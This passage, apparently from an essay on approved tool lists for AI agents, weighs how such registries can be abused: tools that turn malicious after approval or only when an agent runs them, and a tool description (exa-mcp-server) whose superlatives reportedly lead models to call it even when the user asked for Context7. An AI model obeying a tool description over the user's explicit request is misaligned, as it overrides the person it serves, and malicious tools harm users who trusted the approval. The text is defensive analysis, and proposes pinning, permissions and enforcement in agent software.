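Approved lists can also be abused. Whoever controls one decides which developers get customers, and could favour its own products or sell places on the list. An attacker can keep a tool harmless until it is approved and then make it malicious, or take over a tool that is already listed. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a tool that passes the registry's checks and turns malicious only when an agent runs it. By then, users may be less watchful because the tool was approved.

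These are good reasons to keep lists small and separate, but not to give them up. A company can maintain a list for its own agents, so that no single platform controls the market. Pinning blocks later changes to the wording, and permissions limit the damage if a tool's behaviour changes. An attacker who can tune a description in private would also have to get approval under some identity, and would lose that work if the list's owner removed the tool.

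This answer doesn't deal with competition between approved tools. Ye and colleagues describe two real servers that supply programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. The description of Exa's tool contains superlatives and strongly encourages models to use it for any task involving code. They report that, as a result, a model may call it even when the user has asked for Context7, though they don't measure how often. A company could reasonably approve both servers. To make sure the user gets the one they asked for, the agent's software would have to enforce the request instead of leaving the choice to the model.
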